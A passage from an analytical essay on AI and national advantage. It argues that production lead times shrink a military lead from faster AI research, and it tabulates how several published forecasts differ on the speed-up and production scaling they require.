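The time needed for production reduces the military effect of the lead. If both countries need a year to put a new design into service, after two years the leader's forces have equipment based on only the first year of faster research. This delay cuts their equipment lead over a rival that stays at the old pace from 2, 4 or 18 years to 1, 2 or 9. None of these reaches the 20 to 30 years that Aschenbrenner sees in the Gulf War. A longer head start could, but it would also give the rival more time to copy designs and build its own AI.

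The forecasts compare as follows. The entries for time refer to the expansion of production, not to the arrival of AGI.

| Forecast | Required speed-up | Required time to scale production | Most contested assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, *AI 2027* | About 5 times wartime industrial speed | About a year | Superintelligence can shorten nearly every delay |
| AI Futures Project, Plan A | Growth from about 2% to 85% a year | A few years, by 2032–33 | AI that can automate research will soon bring capable robots |
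| Forethought, one country outgrowing the world | Growth that rises with the size of the economy | Output eventually doubles every couple of years or faster | The leader can stop others from copying |
| Sytsma, a lasting economic lead | No fixed figure, but the leader must gain faster than rivals catch up | Depends on how fast investment grows | AGI can fully replace human labour |
| Manufacturing leader overtakes AI leader | Good AI, but not the best | Less time than the AI leader needs | Thinking is a poor substitute for factories |
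| Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology* | None | Decades | AI will do little to speed up its own adoption |
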